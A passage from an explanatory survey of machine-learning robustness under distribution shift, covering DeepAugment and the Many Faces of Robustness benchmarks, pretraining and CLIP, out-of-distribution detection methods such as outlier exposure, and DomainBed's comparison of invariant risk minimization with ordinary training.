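Some months later, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced a more unusual method, DeepAugment, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It starts with two neural networks, one built to compress images and one to sharpen them. Unmodified, each network outputs an image close to its input.

DeepAugment distorts training images by running them through each of two networks that it has randomly altered. It picks the alterations from a list, such as setting some weights to zero, flipping their signs or transposing them, and makes similar changes to the signals passing between layers. The resulting images have odd colors and textures, but the object is still recognizable. DeepAugment saves each image with its original label and draws a new set of weight changes about once every 20 images. Running the whole training set through both networks gives two distorted copies, and the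 classifier trains on these together with the clean images.

A variant called Noise2Net, which uses an untrained network with random weights, did about as well as the original method on one of the new tests (57.6% error against 57.8%). The benefit therefore seems to come from the diversity of the distortions, not from anything the compression and sharpening networks learned about images.

### Four datasets and four hypotheses

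*The Many Faces of Robustness* also contains the broadest test of augmentation and pretraining from this period. Earlier test sets had changed the time, place and camera all at once, which made it hard to tell which methods helped with which change. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore built four new test sets.

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The people who collected ImageNet had been told to exclude such pictures.
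- StreetView StoreFronts has photographs of 20 kinds of business. The training pictures come from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, all taken with a new camera system. Each test set changes one thing: the year, the camera or the country.
- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing, with eight test sets that change the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.
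- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that were blurry when somebody took them.

They used these to test four hypotheses from the literature: that larger models, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), diverse augmentation and pretraining each improve robustness. Most experiments started from a ResNet-50. For pretraining they used ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and ten times as many labeled images as the standard version.

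| Model | Error, ordinary photographs of the 200 classes (%) | Error, ImageNet-R (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, Real Blurry Images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 54.8 |
| + self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 56.5 |
| + speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 68.3 | 56.9 |
| + artistic styles | 8.9 | 58.5 | 69.3 | 56.7 |
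| + AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 (larger model) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 |

The baseline mCE is 76.7% here and 80.6% in the AugMix paper because the teams used different code, so the scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. In this table, combining the two augmentation methods gave the best result on all three shifted tests. This combination lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points, while pretraining on ten times as much labeled data lowered it by 1.1.

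The results changed when the team tested a ResNeXt-101 that other researchers had pretrained on a much larger dataset of about a billion Instagram images, using hashtags as labels.

| Model | mCE, ImageNet-C (%) | Error, ImageNet-R (%) | Error, ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 89.8 |
| + Instagram pretraining | 51.7 | 24.2 | 54.6 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 47.9 | 88.5 |

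Augmentation worked best on artificial corruptions, but Instagram pretraining worked much better on the other two tests. The ImageNet-R result is hard to interpret, because people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram and nobody had filtered them out. The model may have seen thousands of renditions in training. Hendrycks and colleagues could not inspect the images, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this model. They gave more weight to the result from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, where they had more control over the comparison, and concluded that pretraining hardly helped.

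### Storefronts and clothes

Neither approach helped much on the other two datasets. On the storefronts, the ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on new pictures like its training data. A change of year or camera raised this by at most 1.4 points, but in France the error was 56.7%. AugMix gave the best result there, lowering the error to 55.4%, while the three other augmentation methods, including DeepAugment, raised it. The team could test only augmentation on this dataset because each copy of the data had to be deleted after 30 days.

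French shops differ from North American ones in architecture and storefront design, and rotating images or altering their texture does not reproduce these differences. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that augmentation may mainly stop models from relying on texture, or that existing methods may not have been diverse enough to imitate such changes.

On the clothing images, the ResNet-50 had a mean average precision (higher is better) of 77.6 under familiar conditions and averaged 55.1 on the eight shifted sets, a gap of 22.5 points. Some methods raised both scores by about three points, but the gap stayed between 22 and 24 points for every method tested. Deleting random rectangles from the training images to imitate hidden garments raised the score on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6. Repainting the images in artistic styles, which has no obvious connection to hidden garments,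 raised it to 43.2.

Researchers had proposed causal invariance for cases like storefronts in a new country. But the four classes of methods that the team tested didn't include invariance methods, and the paper doesn't cite invariant risk minimization (IRM), which had appeared a year earlier. The datasets were also poorly suited to invariance methods. Each clothing attribute had a single value in training, so an invariance method would have had nothing to compare. The storefront pictures came from three countries, which could in principle have been treated as three environments, but by the count of Rosenfeld and others, three would probably have been too few.

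No method in the study, including augmentation, helped on every shift, and the team suggested that the field might prioritize new methods.

### The dispute over synthetic and natural shifts

Much of the value of AugMix and DeepAugment depends on whether progress on artificial corruptions carries over to unaltered pictures. An early version of the large study by Taori and colleagues, posted online in late 2019, concluded that it mostly does not. Many Faces tried to refute this conclusion, and Taori and colleagues replied in the second version of their study in 2020.

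The evidence that gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to other shifts comes from ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images. Both contain pictures that nobody altered to fool a classifier, and the augmentation methods that helped on ImageNet-C helped on both. Models also ranked similarly on real and simulated blur. Hendrycks and colleagues called this "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. However, the gain was smaller on real blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the average error from 65% to 45% on simulated blur and from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur.

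Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own collection and confirmed part of this. On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 trained with both methods was 10.2 points more accurate than expected from its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, DeepAugment gave no such benefit. They also gave an example of a narrow gain. A model trained on pictures with exaggerated color saturation lost only 1% of accuracy on saturated test images, where an ordinary model lost 12%. On slightly different frames of the same video, it lost 18%, about the same as the ordinary model's 19%.

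Even a single dataset could support either side, depending on which models were compared. Robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R (0.35) across all the models with robustness training or extra data, but the correlation was 0.76 among models that used methods other than adversarial training or extra data.

The two teams largely agreed on the measurements but disagreed about which natural shifts should count. On that point, the evidence favors a narrower claim than either made at first, which is that gains from augmentation carry over when the real shift changes the same features as the augmentation. DeepAugment scrambles textures, which helps with shifts such as cartoons, where a goldfish lacks its usual texture. The photographs in ImageNetV2 have normal textures and are harder for other reasons, so training on scrambled textures helps little.

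### Augmentation as invariance chosen by hand

Augmentation is itself a way to impose invariance. Instead of the average error on the original examples, the developer minimizes the average error on altered copies:

(1/n) Σ E_t [ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)],

where t is a randomly chosen alteration and E_t is the average over alterations. The image changes from x to t(x) but the label y stays put. The developer is therefore asserting that t affects nothing on which the label depends.

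Augmentation can remove the misleading cue in Colored MNIST, the task that Arjovsky and others used to introduce IRM. In the pooled training data, color agrees with the label 85% of the time and the shape of the digit 75% of the time, so ordinary training produces a model that relies more on color. If the developer recolors every digit red or green with equal probability, color agrees with the label only 50% of the time and no longer helps the model predict it. This has much the same effect as removing color. In the original experiment, ordinary training on gray images did better in the test than IRM's practical version.

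Removing the color would also have worked with a single environment, but somebody had to know that color was the problem. The recoloring has to be thorough. If the developer recolors only half of the digits, color still agrees with the label 67.5% of the time (0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 50%), and a model still gains in training from combining color with shape.

In causal terms, the coin toss is an intervention that sets the color at random, which breaks any link between color and label. This is harmless only if color doesn't help determine the correct label. With birds it often does, and Hendrycks and colleagues printed an example in which swapping an image's colors turns a bird into one of a different class. The altered picture keeps its old label, so the model learns something false. They warned that the operations need to be chosen with care, but justified their own choice only by saying that these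 operations roughly preserve the meaning of the image. That amounts to an assumption about which features determine the label, although they never put it in causal language.

Augmentation's other weakness is that it does not change features the designer did not think to vary. When AugMix rotates a photograph of a cow in a pasture, the grass rotates with the cow. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass will give nearly the same answer for the original and both altered copies, so the consistency penalty will be close to zero. On ImageNet-A, whose pictures are harder to classify from such simple cues, DeepAugment and AugMix together raised a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead raised it to 11.4%.

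DeepAugment is a partial exception to the idea that the designer specifies the features, since nobody decides in advance how a damaged network will change a picture. But the designers still chose a process that tends to keep outlines and change textures, and then judged by eye that the objects remained recognizable. IRM was meant to avoid the need for that judgment, but it needs labeled environments.

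### Pretraining and the quality of uncertainty

Pretraining, unlike augmentation, doesn't require a list of alterations. In 2018, Kaiming He and others cast some doubt on its value when they found that networks trained from scratch for long enough could match pretrained ones on standard tasks. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this finding for accuracy but studied other properties. They pretrained networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then trained them briefly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), and compared them with networks trained from scratch.

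| Test | CIFAR-10, from scratch → pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch → pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on adversarial images (%) | 45.8 → 57.4 | 24.3 → 33.5 |
| Error with wrong training labels, averaged over amounts (%) | 28.7 → 15.9 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| Error with very uneven class sizes (%) | 23.7 → 8.0 | 69.7 → 37.8 |
| AUC for detecting unfamiliar images (%) | 91.5 → 94.5 | 69.4 → 83.1 |
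| Calibration error (%) | 6.4 → 2.9 | 13.3 → 3.6 |

Both networks in that row had been trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to cause a mistake. Their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was almost identical (87.3% and 87.1%), so comparing that accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit.

The team checked whether pretraining helped only because its data included the same kinds of objects as the test. They removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, such as dog and bird breeds, from the pretraining data. Adversarial accuracy fell by only about one point, so pretraining on other kinds of photographs seems to have been enough.

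None of the five tests measured accuracy on photographs from a new place or source, so the study could not show that pretraining solves the kind of distribution shift in the hospital examples. But the last two rows concern how well a model's outputs indicate when it may be wrong. Safety agendas had stressed this problem since 2016, and IRM offered no guarantees about it.

### Pretrained language models

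Evidence about real shifts came from text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared 13 language models on seven datasets. They trained each model on one kind of text, such as short reviews by film critics, and tested it on another, such as long reviews by the public. Some models were older designs that started with ready-made word representations and learned the rest of the task from scratch. Others were pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which had already learned from large amounts of text. The table shows the change in score, in points, when the text changed. The task in the first two rows was to judge how similar two sentences are, and in the other rows it was to judge whether a review is positive.

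| Training text → test text | LSTM (older design) | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | −37.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| News headlines → other news sentences | −68.1 | −24.7 | −15.8 |
| Critics' reviews → public reviews | −9.5 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Public reviews → critics' reviews | −26.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 |

The pretrained models usually lost much less than the older ones, but BERT Large lost slightly more than another older design, which dropped 4.4 points going from critics' reviews to public ones. The shift between kinds of news text still badly hurt every model's performance.

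Hendrycks and colleagues did not know why pretraining helped. Larger versions of BERT had gaps as big as smaller ones, so model size did not explain it. The amount of text did not fully explain it either, since BERT had learned from about 3 billion words and word fragments, while one set of the older word representations came from 840 billion. They thought diverse data might be part of the reason, because RoBERTa had trained on more text than BERT and did better. They also noted that language models can pick up accidental shortcuts in a dataset, and that tests like theirs could expose this. A small drop in performance between two kinds of text is encouraging, but it may only mean that the shortcut works in both.

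Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) later tested ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found the pretrained ones less robust than the older designs when part of the data was noisy.

### CLIP

The largest gains on natural image shifts came in March 2021, about half a year before the second safety agenda. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying texts. To classify a new image, a user lists the names of the possible classes, and CLIP picks the one that fits best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's own examples.

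Radford's team had reason to expect zero-shot CLIP to be robust, because a model that has never trained on ImageNet cannot learn correlations that hold only in ImageNet. This reasoning is close to that behind causal invariance. The team tested this expectation by comparing zero-shot CLIP with a version that had a simple classifier fitted to ImageNet's training images. The last column shows EfficientNet-L2, one of the best earlier models, which used 300 million extra images.

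| Test (accuracy, %) | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP fitted to ImageNet | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |

Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shift. No augmentation method had come near this. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet then added 9.2 points on ImageNet itself, which had taken the field about three years to gain, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Of these, only ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, improved clearly. (Part of the drop on ObjectNet has another cause, because zero-shot CLIP used that dataset's own class names, which was worth 2.3 points.)

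This looks like a model picking up spurious correlations from its training set. Radford and colleagues raised that explanation but said they had no confident answer. They also noted that a zero-shot model can still use any spurious correlation found in both the web data and the test. For example, many photos on the web show cows on grass, so a model could use the grass to identify cows in a test with similar photos.

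CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so it was unclear what had made it robust. To separate the possible causes, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model to match the pictures with this text and another to predict the usual class labels. The model trained with text was no more robust than the other. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images alone as the explanation. CLIP's robustness came from the source of its images, and text helped only indirectly, by letting researchers use a wide range of unlabeled web pictures. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) and *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also tied robustness to the pretraining data. In the latter, CLIP models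 pretrained only on the captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust.

That finding supports collecting data rather than changing the training objective, and it fits the IRM paper's suggestion that varied data can sometimes make a special objective unnecessary. But a model may improve on drawings only because its web data contained drawings. Radford's team thought this was the likely reason for CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R. The same problem arose with Instagram, and later audits examined how much web-scale datasets overlap with such tests.

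CLIP was also less robust on inputs unlike its training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that it generally did no better than standard models except on natural shifts. In 2021, Radford's team had reported that zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly. Its web training data contained almost nothing that looked like them. A basic statistical model trained on MNIST's raw pixels got 92.5%. Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalization and instead depends on the assumption that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", which they called naive.

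## Detection experiments: recognizing unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the input to a person or switches to a cautious fallback. The model doesn't have to be right about such inputs, and the developer doesn't have to predict how they will differ from the training data. This fits the safety agendas' goal of detecting when a model is likely to be wrong.

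In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that estimating when a model errs is of great concern to AI safety, citing the agenda Amodei and others had published that year. They warned that a diagnosis model that made confident mistakes instead of flagging hard cases for a person could hold back later uses of machine learning in medicine. Their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel also turned existing datasets into test sets, because earlier work had often used low-quality or proprietary data. Anyone with a trained classifier could start working on the problem without environment labels.

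### The softmax baseline

A classifier computes a number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities as the score. If it is low, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

This probability is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94%, and so do logits of 14, 11 and 10, because the probability depends only on the differences between logits. A network that read handwritten digits gave its top class an average probability of 91% on images of random noise. But its top-class probabilities on real digits were usually higher, and detection depends only on how the two groups rank relative to each other.

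AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC in the pneumonia study, measures this ranking. Here it is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher probability than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60. The familiar image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%, even though the model's average confidence on the unfamiliar images is 73%. Flagging every image that scores below 0.85 would catch two of the three unfamiliar images and wrongly flag one familiar image.

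| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | AUROC (%) | Average confidence on unfamiliar data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random noise | 90 | 91 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Printed characters | 85 | 92 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | Five other subjects | 75 | 65 |
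| Newspaper sentences | Blog sentences | 61 | 93 |

The baseline did worst on blogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel noted were unusually close to the newspaper text.

A year later, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported cutting the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. However, the method's settings were tuned for each source of unfamiliar images using examples from that source, which a real user would not have. The 2021 survey still described the softmax baseline as hard to beat.

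### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Besides the usual labeled examples, the classifier sees a large collection of unrelated images or text, the outliers. Training minimizes

E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[H(U; f(x′))].

The first term is the ordinary error on labeled examples, where f_y(x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In the second term, x′ is an outlier, U gives every class the same probability, and H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the classifier's output f(x′) equals U. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is 2.30 when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and 4.15 when it gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

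The outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from a set of 80 million small web images, excluding any that also appeared in the CIFAR sets. The test used other kinds of unfamiliar images. In the table, a false alarm is a familiar image that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Training data | AUROC, baseline → outlier exposure (%) | False alarms, baseline → outlier exposure (%) |
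|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 → 97.8 | 34.9 → 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 → 87.9 | 62.7 → 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9 → 92.2 | 66.3 → 14.0 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 → 90.6 | 63.5 → 28.2 |

A classifier of house numbers got better at flagging emojis after exposure to photographs of natural scenes as example outliers, so the outliers did not have to resemble the test inputs. They did need to be real and varied, because when noisy copies of the training images were used instead, the network memorized the noise and did not learn to detect other unfamiliar inputs. As with augmentation and pretraining, the gain came from adding diverse data to ordinary training, and nobody had to specify which features were causal.

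A 9.5% false alarm rate is still high if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If ten of every 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the improved CIFAR-10 detector would catch nine or ten of them but raise about 950 false alarms, compared with about 3,490 for the baseline. Operators would soon learn to ignore the improved detector, as the 2021 agenda warned.

Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy. In 2018 the team chose λ to keep the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a different set of outliers and tested it on covariate shifts, where the images are altered but still belong to the known classes. Outlier exposure lowered its accuracy on these images by more than 10%. A classifier trained to be unsure about a wide range of images may also become unsure about altered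 images it could otherwise have recognized.

### Random noise and missing features

Some detectors fail to flag random noise, even though it looks nothing like a photograph. One approach trains a model to estimate how probable an image is, assuming that unfamiliar images will be improbable. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and found that it usually rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures, giving an AUROC of 15.8%. Outlier exposure raised this to 75.8%. On noise in which each value is one of two extremes, outlier exposure raised the AUROC only from 44.2% to 56.5%, where guessing would score 50%. A softmax detector with outlier exposure scored 99.8% on the same kind of noise, so the failure depends on the method.

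The problem persisted in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their safety agenda that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag unseen random noise. They considered this a symptom of the deeper difficulty of learning features that also work for anomalies nobody has seen.

In 2022, Dietterich, who had coauthored the outlier exposure paper, and Guyer proposed the "familiarity hypothesis" to explain a related weakness. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes it as the idea that detectors mainly respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Such a detector might accept an X-ray showing normal lungs and a swallowed battery, because all the familiar features are present. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) found that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that are truly new features.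 In *COSTARR* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues wrote that existing methods for recognizing unknown classes still worked this way, and they got better results by also using information that the classifier normally discards.

The test sets had problems too. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked the collections that researchers used as unfamiliar images for ImageNet classifiers. In some of them, more than half of the images contained an object from a class the model knew. A detector would have lost points for correctly treating those images as familiar.

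### New classes with a familiar background

Most of these tests used inputs in which both the objects and the backgrounds were unfamiliar. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested new objects on familiar backgrounds, such as a boat on water shown to a classifier of waterbirds and land birds. They varied how often each kind of bird appeared on its usual background in training, then tested the classifier on scenes of water or land and on unrelated images. The table gives the share of each type that the detector wrongly accepted as familiar when it accepted 95% of the familiar images.

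| Birds on their usual background in training (%) | Water and land scenes missed (%) | Unrelated images missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.9 | 19.2 |
| 70 | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| 90 | 74.4 | 51.3 |

Results varied widely between runs, but the same pattern appeared on two other datasets. In the bird experiments, the classifier labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds. A spurious correlation therefore makes both the prediction and the warning about unfamiliar inputs less reliable.

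Detectors that use a network's internal features did much better on unrelated images than those that use its output. One that measures an image's distance from the center of each class missed 0.8% of these images, compared with 47.5% for the softmax baseline. On the water and land scenes, it still missed 69.4%, compared with 74.7% for the baseline.

Rosenfeld and others had proved a theorem about invariant risk minimization (IRM) with too few training environments, and Ming and colleagues extended it to detection. They proved that if a classifier uses a misleading combination of background features, it can assign any level of confidence to some inputs that contain no real evidence for any class. In the earlier example of cows and camels, such a classifier would label an empty field a cow with near certainty if the field were green and bright enough. A classifier that used only the stable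 features would assign cow and camel equal probability, so a detector could flag the field.

Successful invariance would thus improve detection, but the available methods did not achieve it. Training with IRM lowered the share of missed scenes from 74.2% to 72.4% on the bird task and from 71.3% to 70.1% on a face task. Both changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

Later detectors made progress on some of these tests. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPROD and compared it with 11 existing methods. SPROD averages the features of each class, finds the training images that these averages misclassify, and computes separate averages for them. It flags an image as unfamiliar if the image is far from all of the averages. The table shows AUROC in percent for SPROD, the softmax baseline and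 the best existing method, which measures the distance to the nearest training images.

| Task | Unfamiliar images | Softmax baseline | Nearest neighbors | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or land birds | Backgrounds alone | 62.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Hair color | Bald men | 46.0 | 54.5 | 61.6 |
| City or country cars | Backgrounds, some with a misleading object | 38.5 | 91.1 | 97.4 |
| 24 kinds of animals | Two other kinds, similar backgrounds | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
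| 100 ImageNet classes | Misleading cues alone, such as bird feeders | 83.1 | 77.4 | 85.3 |

The baseline did worse than guessing on two of the tasks. SPROD nearly solved the two tasks with artificial backgrounds but scored lower on the three with real photographs.

### Known classes with a reversed correlation

In all of these tests, the right response is to reject the input because its class is new. Causal invariance addresses a different case, in which the class is known but a spurious feature now points to the wrong answer.

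Inputs from a shifted distribution may still be familiar. In Colored MNIST, 32.5% of the pooled training images show a digit in the color that usually goes with the other class, compared with 70% of the test images. A detector that examines one image at a time would have to flag a kind of image that makes up about a third of its training data. A monitor that compared whole batches could detect the increase, but it could not identify which of the model's two clues, digit shape or color, had stopped working.

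Under pure concept shift, no detector that scores only the input can work. In the earlier example of two hospitals that label the same mix of scans differently, any score computed from the scan alone has the same distribution at both, so its AUROC is 50%. Causal invariance would not help there either. It has an advantage over detection only if some stable feature still predicts the label after the spurious one has reversed.

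Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing this case in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low and measured accuracy on the remaining examples. They grouped the examples in each of five datasets by label and by a spurious feature. One dataset had chest X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet.

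Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But it lowered accuracy for the group on which the model already did worst in a hair color recognition task. The worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell on the bird, X-ray and online comment datasets. It rose from 65% to 75% on a language task when the model answered half of the questions, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

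Letting a model abstain when it is unsure can lower its accuracy on the cases it does answer, because a model that relies on a spurious feature may be most confident when that feature points to the wrong answer. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 100 patients who have fluid but no tube. If it abstains on 30 of the correct cases and 20 of the wrong ones, the doctor sees only the 50 confident answers, of which 10 are right. Accuracy for these patients has dropped from 40% to 20%.

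Jones and colleagues then trained models to minimize the error of the worst group instead of the average error. With these models, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. The training method requires a group label for each example, much as IRM requires an environment label. The result suggests that detection works better once training has reduced a model's reliance on the spurious feature, and that the two approaches are therefore complementary. This evidence was available to safety researchers a year before the 2021 agenda. However, the study tested only confidence-based abstention on groups that were rare in training, and other detectors might do better.

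### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that common detectors fail because they don't measure what users care about. Some measure how unsure the model is about which known class to choose, and others measure how far the input's features are from those seen in training. But a classifier can learn to separate cats from dogs without learning what distinguishes an airplane from both. When the team trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, a distance-based detector could hardly tell dogs from familiar images (AUROC 53.7%). Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on the model's output missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

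Larger models improved detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues looked for the best score that a model's features allow by training a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have examples of both. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test. Existing detectors did considerably worse.

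Detectors also react to changes that don't affect an image's class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) showed that newer detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than the softmax baseline does. Three of them ranked one ordinary image as more familiar than 99% of images from unknown classes. After a modest change that altered neither the label nor the model's prediction, they ranked it as more familiar than only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of those images.

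For this reason, Li and colleagues advised developers to decide whether a model should handle a shift or flag it. A hospital would usually prefer a model that works with a new scanner to one that rejects every scan from it. Augmentation trains a model to give the same prediction despite such differences, which makes its predictions less useful for detecting them. A causally invariant model would have the same limitation.

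Language models need different detectors because most of them generate text instead of choosing among fixed classes. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summarization model that receives a cooking recipe. Its method combines information from individual tokens (words or word fragments) and improved detection in summarization and translation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that further training on familiar data can improve detection in language models. Researchers also use language models to help detect unfamiliar images. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a model that handles both text and images to generate possible outliers, which extends outlier exposure without requiring a collection of real ones.

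Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, used the older out-of-distribution detection methods to detect false statements by language models. Choosing the next token is a classification among all possible tokens, so they could adapt detectors built for classifiers. The adapted detectors need no extra training and only one sample of the model's answer. These detectors were accurate on reasoning tasks, where existing methods of detecting false statements had been less effective than on simple questions.

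## Head-to-head comparisons of invariance methods with ordinary training

In July 2020, a year after the paper on invariant risk minimization (IRM) appeared, two of its four authors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared IRM with ordinary training (ERM) on seven image datasets. IRM's results were mediocre, and they are harder to dismiss because neither researcher had an obvious reason to want the method to fail.

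### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for training on several domains and predicting in a new one. Each team used its own networks, datasets and way of choosing settings, so nobody could tell which methods worked best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed that runs every method under the same conditions. Its first version covered nine methods, including ERM, IRM, group DRO (which gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors) and CORAL (which makes the averages and correlations of a network's features match across domains).

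Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and a version with rotated digits, contain handwritten digits. The others contain photographs from several collections, pictures from wildlife cameras in different places, or images of objects in several styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, they trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out, repeating this until they had tested on every domain. They tried 20 random combinations of settings each time and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

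Every method started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used augmented images, except on the digit datasets. The comparison therefore measures what IRM's invariance penalty adds to pretraining and augmentation. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "oracle" columns use the settings that did best on data from the test domain.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
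| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS (photo collections) | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
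| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

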